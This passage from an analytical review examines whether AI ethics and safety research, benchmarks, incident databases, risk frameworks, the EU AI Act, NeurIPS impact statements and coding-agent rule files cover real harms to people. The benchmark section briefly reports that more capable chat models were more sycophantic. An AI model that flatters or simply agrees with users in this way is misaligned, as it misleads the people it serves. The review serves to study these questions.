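They first gave each model a capability score. They collected its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them along the direction in which the models differed most (the first principal component), which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. Then they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and there are $m$ models with no ties, the correlation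 is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

If five models rank in the same order on both tests, except that the last two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 0.4 as low.

| Test | What it is meant to assess | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
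| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

Most of the bias tests therefore passed, and more capable models were more sycophantic. A test with a high correlation can still help prevent harm. If a better model stops repeating a dangerous medical myth, patients benefit even if nobody calls the improvement safety research. The complaint is that the developer gets credit, based on the score, for safety work it may not have done.

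In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 56 benchmarks and 53 models to study whether tests with the same stated subject ranked models in a similar order. Tests of capability usually did, but tests of bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often didn't. In their sample, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

In one question from BBQ, a common bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. (Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 with capability for the BBQ questions that do supply enough information.) BBQ accuracy is often the only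 bias result in recent commercial releases, so a buyer may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

Sound tests of bias can also agree weakly, because "bias" covers several distinct problems and a model can have one without the others. A single score can therefore mislead. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that people commonly read the result as a measurement of a model's safety. Yet two models with the same average could endanger different people. Tests of AI agents, which operate software for users, have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of such tests, cites a check in which four of them showed little agreement about 12 models.

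*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks defined in advance and 79 percent relied on pass or fail rates. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The benchmarks rarely tested for problems already known from ethics research, such as greater harm to vulnerable groups.

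Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 15.2 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05 percent of requests were about self-harm and 5.93 percent were for sexual content. Per 100,000 requests of all kinds, that gives about 1 failure involving self-harm and about 900 involving sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) But one answer that helps someone kill himself is far worse than one explicit story, so the calculation still needs a measure of severity.

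### Present injuries and future catastrophes

Critics of AI safety argue that its focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Some prominent researchers have given critics reason to make it. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

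The argument for putting catastrophe first is that its scale could outweigh its low probability. Suppose one project would save 50 patients from misdiagnosis, and another would reduce the chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people. The second project saves 80 lives on average if it lowers that chance by one in 100 million, but only eight if it lowers it by one in a billion. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk well enough to tell which figure is right, so the ranking depends on judgement. Critics can reasonably object to letting such a guess override an injury that doctors can document, though defenders can reply that it makes no sense to wait for documented victims when a disaster would leave no survivors.

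Safety researchers also complain that the harms they study are neglected. Hagendorff noted in a review that most early guidelines left out severe future harms, and Roytburg and Miller say that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't engage with long-term catastrophic risks. The two sides dispute whether extinction is likely, and whether it counts as a neglected harm depends partly on the answer, though an unlikely danger can still deserve research.

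Silva and Oduro's paper counts give little support to the argument that safety research distracts from work on present harms. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of everything the ten conferences accepted. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, and paper counts don't measure funding or political attention.

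Most of the new safety papers weren't about catastrophes either. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming by models, methods for controlling them, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Much of the other work, including interpretability, may be meant to help prevent catastrophes. The collection also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much of this research appears.

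The critics have a stronger case about company policies. AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Silva and Oduro, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), point out that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black housing applicants would not trigger any action under them. The exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which includes harm from ordinary use.

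The international report treats safety more broadly than these companies do, grouping risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on whole systems such as society. Roytburg and Miller accuse the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), of largely neglecting bias and fairness. But Yu and colleagues cite the report as a catalogue of harms that starts with bias, so at most it gives these topics too little emphasis.

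Some present-day harms come from safety measures, such as toxicity filters that penalise speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro list several studies of such harms, including one on alignment training, that researchers published as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms. Researchers have studied these harms, but an engineer who searches the safety literature for a filter's side effects would probably miss their work.

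## Starting from the harm: incident records and overlooked groups

A researcher can also start with people who got hurt and check whether guidelines and research cover what happened to them. The usual source is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems went wrong. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), a set of recommendations on incident reporting, AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system.

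Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, analysed 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, most of them from the AI Incident Database (AIID). They drew their categories from the incidents instead of fixing them beforehand, so their study can help show whether people who work without principle labels notice different victims. An incident could fall under more than one category, and the two coders agreed closely on most categories.

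| Issue | Incidents (of 150) |
|---|---|
| Poor performance | 48 |
| Racial discrimination | 38 |
| Physical safety | 32 |
| Unfair evaluation of people | 22 |
| Gender discrimination | 19 |
| Privacy | 12 |
| Illegal or unethical use | 11 |
| Mental health | 4 |

Wei and Zhou compared these results with the three most common principles in Jobin and colleagues' review and found them consistent. They matched racial and gender discrimination with justice and fairness, and physical safety with non-maleficence. None of their categories corresponded to transparency, but they argued that many of the failures happened because nobody could predict what an opaque system would do.

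This comparison was almost certain to succeed, because "non-maleficence" fits nearly any injury. A harder test would check, for each incident, such as a factory robot injuring a worker, whether any earlier guideline had described that injury and specified who must prevent it. Wei and Zhou themselves consider the guidelines too vague for people to know how to follow them.

Not every incident harms a person, either. One of the cases cited for poor performance is Elon Musk's admission that robots had slowed Tesla's production.

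### How an injury gets into a database

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The number of reported incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the count for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. Some of this growth may come from wider use of AI or greater interest from reporters. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the lack of robust monitoring and reporting as the most notable problem in the field.

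How far the records mislead depends on the type of harm. If $N$ people suffer a harm, a share $a$ of them learn that AI was involved, and a share $p$ of those get their story into the press, the number of reports will be about

$$R = N \times a \times p$$

Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 10,000 applicants, 1 percent of them find out that software scored them, and 1 percent of those reach a reporter, which produces one report. Suppose also that boys at several schools make fake nude images of 100 classmates, 90 percent of the girls find out, and a fifth of those cases reach the press, which produces 18 reports. The database would show 18 times as many victims of fake images as of the hiring tool, although the tool had harmed 100 times as many people.

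Hidden scoring sometimes comes to light. AIID's latest batch includes an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. Wei and Zhou likewise write that racial discrimination can go on inside an algorithm without its victims knowing.

Incident counts also depend on where reporters and editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. Fifteen come from Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political manipulation. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, so its large share probably reflects how the incidents were found. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election, looked through the local coverage and then worked backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The 15 cases also suggest that similar searches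 might find more incidents in other countries whose news rarely reaches the international press. In Wei and Zhou's collection, 89 incidents happened in the United States, China or the United Kingdom, 40 were global, and only 21 came from all other countries combined.

Records can also come years late. Maryland police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly because of a false lead from facial recognition, and AIID added the case in 2026.

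Slow harms are the hardest to record because they may never produce an event. AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, defines an incident as something "sudden" that becomes public. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company can't give a date when the harm happened.

### Incidents, frameworks and policy compared

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects lists of AI risks rather than incidents. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers only eight subdomains. Unfair discrimination appears in 63 percent of the frameworks, cyberattacks and weapons in 60 percent, and privacy in 56 percent. The least common are risks from several AI systems interacting (7 percent) and the welfare of AI systems (3 percent, or two documents).

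The ranking has been fairly stable. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports figures from an earlier version, in which discrimination was also at 63 percent and privacy was at 61. Competition between developers has risen the most among the subdomains the article lists, from 12 to 21 percent.

The same project uses language models to sort AIID's incidents into these subdomains, so the incidents can be compared directly with the frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident overview shows more incidents involving malicious actors than any other kind, and the vast majority of those are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Only 37 percent of the frameworks mention that subdomain. Socioeconomic or environmental risks appear in 77 percent of the frameworks, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* records no more than three such incidents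 in any year from 2015 to 2025.

Neither figure shows where the most harm occurs. Reporters can write about a scam because it has a victim, a date and often a sum of money, while carbon emissions and gradually falling wages cause harm without a recognizable incident. Some of the gap also depends on who classifies the incidents, since Atherton put five of AIID's 148 new incidents under employment, pricing and similar economic harms.

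The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) provides a third ranking, based on more than 1,000 government documents classified by language models. Security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency received the widest coverage. Environmental harm, the concentration of power, the devaluation of human work, AI welfare and multi-agent risks received the least. Most of the documents come from the US federal government, and the models tended to score texts too highly when they used governance language, which may have inflated the result for governance failure.

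Environmental harm appears in more than a third of the frameworks, but in few government documents and almost no incident reports. How neglected it seems depends on which of these collections one reads.

Sorting incidents is also difficult. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on harm severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Rankings of the worst incidents are therefore less trustworthy than counts of broad types.

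Comparisons of incident records with research often leave out many of the incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI companies' policies on reporting security flaws with academic research and real incidents. The researchers started with 1,130 AIID incidents but could use only the 320 they linked to 47 companies. That was reasonable for a study of company policies, but it leaves out people harmed by software that nobody could identify or whose developer is unknown.

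### Groups that disappear into a category

In *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum (2021) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute started with a group, nonhumans, rather than an incident. They checked whether work on AI ethics values animals, nature or AI systems for their own sake, not only for their usefulness to people.

| Collection | Items that give nonhumans no such attention |
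|---|---|
| Guidelines collected by Jobin and colleagues | 76 of 84 |
| Projects to build artificial general intelligence | 40 of 45 |
| Chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 38 of 44 |
| Chapters in the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 13 of 17 |

Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 14 of the same 84 guidelines. Since only eight guidelines treat nonhumans as valuable for their own sake, at least six of those 14 must call for protecting the environment only for people's benefit. The count doesn't separate these two positions, although they could lead to different decisions about, say, a data centre that would destroy a habitat nobody visits.

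The standard is demanding enough that a guideline requiring a company to halve its emissions would count as ignoring nonhumans if its stated reason was human health, even though animals would benefit too.

*Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, a 2023 framework by Coghlan and Parker, is one of the few works devoted to animals. Slattery and colleagues included it in their repository, but their taxonomy has no subdomain for animals, so they coded it only under "environmental harm". Their description of that subdomain covers electricity, emissions, water and rare metals. Readers can't tell from the percentages that one of the 74 frameworks is about injuries to animals.

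This is the clearest example so far of a category hiding a harm that someone had described. But it doesn't show that anyone later overlooked animals because of the category. The repository also keeps each risk in its original wording, so a reader who searches the database itself can still find the mentions of animals.

Wei and Zhou's study also obscures harm to disabled people. Facebook's software routinely misidentified adaptive clothing, which is designed for disabled people, and blocked it from the platform. Wei and Zhou mention this as an example of an algorithm misidentifying products. They have categories for racial and gender discrimination but none for disability, so a reader of their totals can't tell that the incident affected disabled people in particular. They weren't working from a list of principles, but any set of eight categories will leave out some victims.

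Children are easier to find because Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for them in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so. The OECD's incident monitor supplied 1,143 of these, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47, though removing duplicates may have affected the split. For each incident, the coders recorded one harm to the child, one wider harm and one main failure.

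Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to a child (316 incidents), and the coders recorded sexual exploitation in another 131. The most common psychological harms were addiction or compulsive use (79) and self-harm (69). In 779 incidents (59 percent), the coders traced the main failure to how people had deployed, designed or governed the product, and in only 196 to the model's own behaviour. At a school near Baltimore, for example, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues consider the model's error ordinary and blame the severity of the incident on the lack of a human check before the police responded.

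Coders agreed only moderately on these failures (Krippendorff's alpha, interpreted much like kappa, was 0.67), and Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. They also caution that the ranking of harms reflects which harms reach the public, and that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event to report.

Because each incident is coded for only one harm, the harm totals miss some reported cases of dependency. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI chatbot. The coders accurately recorded the harm as loss of life, so the case doesn't count towards the totals for psychological harm. They preserved the connection to dependency by listing "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" as the main failure, as they did in 145 other incidents.

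### Three harms traced

Coverage in these collections is very different for dependence on companion chatbots, sexual images made without consent and psychological injury to data workers. The best evidence on guidelines is still two 2019 reviews, one of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues and one of 21 by Hagendorff.

Slattery and colleagues' subdomains are much broader than the three harms. The subdomain for fraud and manipulation includes students cheating on essays as well as humiliating sexual images, and the one for inequality and worse jobs includes mass unemployment as well as the mistreatment of data workers. The subdomain descriptions cite frameworks for each point, so counting these citations gives a minimum number of frameworks that mention each specific harm. The true numbers are probably higher, because nearly all the citations are to the first 43 frameworks that Slattery and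 colleagues collected.

| Source | Dependence on companion chatbots | Sexual images without consent | Psychological injury to data workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early guidelines | 2 of 84 cited for psychological harm of any kind | None reported | 1 of 21 on hidden costs, including labour |
| Risk frameworks (74): broad subdomain | 33% | 37% | 44% |
| Risk frameworks: specific harm | At least 4 | At least 4 | At least 3, on exploitative work |
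| AI research papers | None found in 9,439, by a search without the word "companion" | No separate count | 58 of 4,226 ethics papers mainly on labour of any kind |
| Measures and tests | Tests usually score one reply at a time | None among 231 measures of interpersonal harm | No outside evaluations; 15 of 186 release reports mention such labour |
| Incident records | 79 of 1,331 child incidents coded as addiction or compulsive use | 316 of 1,331 child incidents coded as sexualisation | No group of its own in AIID's latest roundup |

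**Companion chatbots.** The 79 incidents may include compulsive use of other products, such as social media feeds, so they are only a rough measure of dependence on companion chatbots. AIID's latest batch has 11 incidents about chatbots and personal risk, most of which involve violence, suicide or delusions. A user who becomes dependent without such a crisis is unlikely to appear in these records.

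A related problem is that evaluators usually check a conversation one turn at a time, as Jiao and colleagues point out. Weeks of affectionate messages can make a teenager dependent even if each reply is acceptable on its own. To detect this, a tester would have to follow whole relationships, which takes months and raises ethical difficulties if the users are children.

Attention to sexual images has changed the most. Wei and Zhou's example of a deepfake was a fake video of Barack Obama made by researchers. The latest AIID batch has 12 incidents of synthetic sexual abuse, including two alleged violations of the US Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing such images. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's timeline.

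The victims often have no contact with the AI system. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which then spread through messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so an age check on its users could not have protected them if the boys passed it, but restricting what the app would generate could have.

The lack of measures in the table is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because Rismani and colleagues finished their database search in August 2023, soon after image generators became widely available, and the guidelines are older still. A label such as "privacy" or "non-maleficence" may have drawn attention away from these images, but the dates are a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

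**Data workers.** Of the three, psychological injury to data workers appears least in incident records. People label training data before a model's release, and the MIT AI Risk Repository places only 2 percent of reported incidents before deployment, compared with 13 percent of the risks in the 74 frameworks. Content moderators also work after release, but their injuries tend to build up over months of viewing violent material and may not count as an event.

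Wei and Zhou's collection includes 14 incidents in which employers such as Amazon and Starbucks used AI to supervise staff, but it has no category for the people who prepare the data. AIID's latest batch includes the case of a trafficked worker in Myanmar whom a criminal operation forced to run scams with an AI platform. Atherton reasonably listed the case under scams, so his total for employment harms excludes it.

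These results partly test whether labels cause neglect. Wei and Zhou started with injuries and used no preset categories, but they didn't single out data workers either. This suggests the neglect has other causes, such as how rarely outsiders see the work. The more recent projects are a weaker test because they drew on earlier lists. Jiao and colleagues took their main categories largely from existing taxonomies, and Slattery and colleagues built theirs from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models.

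### Research under other names

Specialists in other fields study all three harms, often without using the terms that reviewers of AI literature search for. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the harms are neglected.

Psychologists have written about "parasocial" relationships, one-sided attachments to performers and characters, since the 1950s. Jiao and colleagues use the term for children's dependence on chatbots, and draw on studies of how children respond to machines that talk. A search for "AI safety" and "addiction" would miss much of this work. Jiao and colleagues believe theirs is the first large incident study restricted to minors, but they say that earlier researchers studied children through surveys, laboratory evaluations and single cases.

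For sexual images, the relevant terms include "image-based sexual abuse" and "child sexual abuse material". Criminologists, lawyers and child-protection organisations studied both before image generators existed. AI makes the images much easier to produce, but a researcher who wants to know how victims fare at school or whether removing the images helps can build on that work.

Labour researchers have also documented the work of content moderators. The information scholar Sarah Roberts interviewed moderators for her book *Behind the Screen* (2019), and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Reuel and colleagues' finding that no outsider had evaluated a model's effects on such workers shows a gap in one kind of evaluation, but nobody at an AI company could reasonably say that the danger was unknown.

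The objection refutes the broad claim that these harms are unstudied, but some gaps remain. A study of moderators at a social network can't show how many people suffered while preparing the data for a particular model, because the developer often doesn't disclose whom it employs. Nor can research on attachment to television characters show what happens when the character answers, remembers the viewer's secrets and is available all night. These narrower questions are more likely to have been neglected than "labour" or "dependence" as a whole.

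It also matters whether decision-makers know about the other field. If psychologists have the relevant evidence but a chatbot's designers never read it, users are no safer than if the evidence didn't exist. But the company could hire a psychologist now, whereas an unstudied harm would need new research first.

Evidence about nonhumans needs the same care. Owe and Baum searched guidelines, AI projects and books on AI ethics, which is a good way to find out what people in AI ethics value, but their corpus would not include an agricultural scientist's study of how automated milking affects cows. Coghlan and Parker describe dedicated work on AI and animals as relatively rare, but name several exceptions.

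The welfare of AI systems looks neglected in one collection and comparatively well covered in another. It is the rarest of Slattery and colleagues' 24 subdomains, at 3 percent, but in the two books that Owe and Baum examined, the moral status of AI was the only nonhuman topic to get dedicated attention. Philosophers interested in consciousness had reason to write those chapters, while the compilers of risk lists were mostly thinking about dangers to people. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that covered only one category of risk, so a large literature on AI welfare could exist without raising the 3 percent figure.

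## What the labels become in law, impact statements and code

Most of the guidelines discussed so far are not binding. When a law, a conference or an employer makes someone act on a principle, that person has to decide what that means in practice, and outsiders can look at the result. If the details are worked out at this stage, their absence from the guidelines matters less.

### Transparency in the AI Act

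The EU's AI Act uses the word "transparency" for two different sets of duties. One set, in Article 13, covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and public benefits. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must give the organisation that uses it (the deployer) instructions covering how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. This is far more exact than "AI should be transparent", but the information goes to the employer or agency that bought the software, not to the person it assesses.

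Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it's obvious, and to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties protect people against deception, which is only one kind of harm. In Almendralejo, where students used an app to make nude images of classmates, a notice that the pictures were artificial would have prevented little of the harm to the girls.

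A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 does more for them. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not market a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban probably wouldn't apply to the students, because the Act doesn't count private users as deployers, but it would apply to the app's maker. The drafters specified the victim, the injury and the company that must prevent it, without naming any principle.

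The Act also settles a conflict that Jobin and colleagues found unresolved in the guidelines. Checking a system for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which people have good reason to keep private. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system may use such data for this purpose if no other data will do, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The July amendments extend this permission to other systems. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups that opposed the amendments, objects that the extension could make using sensitive data normal rather than exceptional.

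### Naming the people at risk

Article 27 requires answers to almost exactly the questions that guideline writers tend to leave open. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page lists six things the assessment must contain. The invented benefits agency with the fraud-flagging system might respond to each as follows.

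| What the deployer must describe | A careful answer | A thin answer |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Flags go to a caseworker, who decides whether to stop payments | The system supports caseworkers |
| How long and how often | Every claim, monthly, for two years | Continuously |
| The groups likely to be affected | Claimants with irregular earnings, which the system often misreads | All claimants |
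| The specific risks of harm to them | A false flag stops the money that pays the rent | Possible bias |
| Human oversight | The caseworker checks wage records before any cut | A human is in the loop |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Repay within three days; a named office hears complaints | Follow the usual complaints procedure |

In the careful answers, a vague principle gains content late in the process, as defenders of guidelines expect, but the thin answers show that a form can't guarantee this. Because Article 27 requires "specific" risks, an official would have grounds to object to "possible bias". But the agency assesses itself and then notifies the supervising authority, so a lot depends on whether anyone there reads the answers critically. The article also doesn't require the agency to ask claimants what they fear.

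The assessment leaves some people out. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI usually doesn't have to carry one out. Organisations that do must name the groups affected by the system's use, but they needn't name the workers who labelled its training data. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

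No deployer has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet, because the July amendments postponed the duty by 16 months. A notice from the Slovenian regulator, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, confirms that the duties on chatbots and deepfakes were not deferred. The current dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
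| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| The ban on intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 27, for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

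A high-risk system that a private company puts on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. EDRi points out that this rewards providers for releasing products early.

### How organisations assess rights now

The best evidence of what deployers might write is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

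The interviewees tended to miss the rights most closely tied to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment the right to work, and nobody in law enforcement the presumption of innocence. It looks as if two familiar labels, privacy and non-discrimination, drew their attention away from other rights. A more mundane explanation is that EU law has required data protection assessments for years, so organisations have forms and staff for them. If people assess what the law requires, Article 27 could lead them to consider more rights. A model developer also told Reuel and colleagues that legal requirements were one of its reasons for testing.

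FRA carried out the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, when the Act was new and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The results are therefore a baseline rather than a test of Article 27. Several interviewees asked for templates, and the EU's AI Office was still developing one when FRA published the report.

The July amendments may make it easier for deployers to carry a focus on data protection into the new assessments. Deployers can now meet parts of Article 27 by referring to their data protection assessment, provided it already covers the point. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplication but fears that deployers will claim the older document covers everything. That fear is reasonable, since the interviewees concentrated on data protection. A benefits agency could describe in detail how it encrypts claimants' records without assessing whether its system could leave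 them unable to pay their rent.

A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a "preparatory" task. FRA describes software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish which country they come from. If the software is wrong and nobody corrects it, the person could lose protection. Interviewees who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Providers still have to register these exemptions, but the amendments removed the reasons for them from the public entry, so outsiders will find it harder to challenge a bad exemption.

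### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's positive and negative consequences for society. The official instructions didn't list any principles to cover, so the statements can show what researchers think of when they aren't given a set of labels.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10 percent of the papers effectively opted out, though the figure could be from 7 to 11 percent, depending on how one classifies 74 ambiguous statements.

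Opting out was most common in theory papers (25 percent) and least common in papers on the social aspects of machine learning (1 percent). This roughly fits the conference's guidance, which allowed very theoretical papers to omit the impact statement. Statements in health papers averaged 265 words, but those in papers on computer vision, the field behind facial recognition, averaged only 166.

Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes in the statements. Ashurst and colleagues judged this partly from the most frequent words, a method that can't distinguish a serious discussion from a passing mention. Still, the statements covered much the same topics as the guidelines. The requirement can't have caused this, because it came with no official list of topics, but many of the researchers had probably met the labels elsewhere.

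Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that they varied in how precisely they described consequences. A few were very specific, such as one by Coston and colleagues about parole decisions. Others named a field where people might use the work but didn't say what would happen there, or said that the consequences depended on the application and were hard to discuss. Many consequences were technical. For example, an author might write that a method makes systems more robust without adding that a more robust self-driving car could hit fewer people.

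Some authors discussed labour and the environment, which the early guidelines rarely covered, so asking an open-ended question can reveal harms that a short list of principles would miss.

Authors had good reasons to keep the statements vague. The conference said it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but it also said it might reject papers on ethical grounds, so describing possible injuries frankly could look risky. Ashurst and colleagues found more language about benefits than about drawbacks, and they list the incentive to downplay harm among the problems with the requirement. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which respondents saw the statement as a burden and most had spent less than two hours on it.

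NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and replaced the statement with a checklist that includes the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The question at least focuses on harm, which authors had tended to play down. But an author can truthfully answer yes after writing one vague sentence, so a reviewer would learn from the answer only that the paper mentions harm, not who might be harmed.

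### Rules for coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents to write software often give them standing instructions in text files. *Ethics by Configuration* examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Two language models searched the files for statements that matched one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and found at least one in 39.4 percent of the files and 61.5 percent of the projects. The researchers then read 702 samples across the eight principles to see what form each principle took in the instructions.

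| Principle | Share of all files | Most common form in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain what you changed and why |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other secrets from leaking |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Don't damage files or other people's work |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Support different languages and regions |
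| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people object to your decisions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave the thinking and writing to people |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Don't overburden the project's community |

Unlike many guidelines, these are instructions someone can follow. But they mostly protect people close to the work. Fifty-seven percent of the samples mention developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20 percent mention end users or society.

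None of the 93 files in the fairness sample deals with discrimination or bias. Instructions about either are therefore rare, but some may exist among the roughly 2,240 fairness files. If a share $q$ of all the fairness files contained one, the chance of drawing 93 files without any would be $(1-q)^{93}$, which falls below 5 percent only when $q$ is above about 3.2 percent. Some 70 files could therefore contain such an instruction, and the sample would still have had about a 5 percent chance of missing them all.

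The researchers matched programmers' instructions to principles by content, and acknowledge that some may simply reflect good software engineering. A programmer who wants every button translated into 11 languages may just want more customers. The researchers filed that instruction under fairness, but programmers probably didn't start with the principle, so the result can't show that the label led anyone to forget about discrimination.

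Much of the software also makes no decisions about people. Telling an agent to avoid racial bias while it repairs a file compression tool would achieve nothing. The accessibility rules, however, are concrete and help disabled users. They require text descriptions of images, sufficient contrast, and controls that work from a keyboard. Wei and Zhou's study started from injuries, but its incident categories didn't include disability, so the "fairness" files are more informative on this point.

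The omission would be serious in a project that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claims, but *Ethics by Configuration* doesn't separate such projects from the rest. Separating them would be the obvious way to tell sensible adaptation from neglect, and researchers could start with the projects' own descriptions of what their software does.

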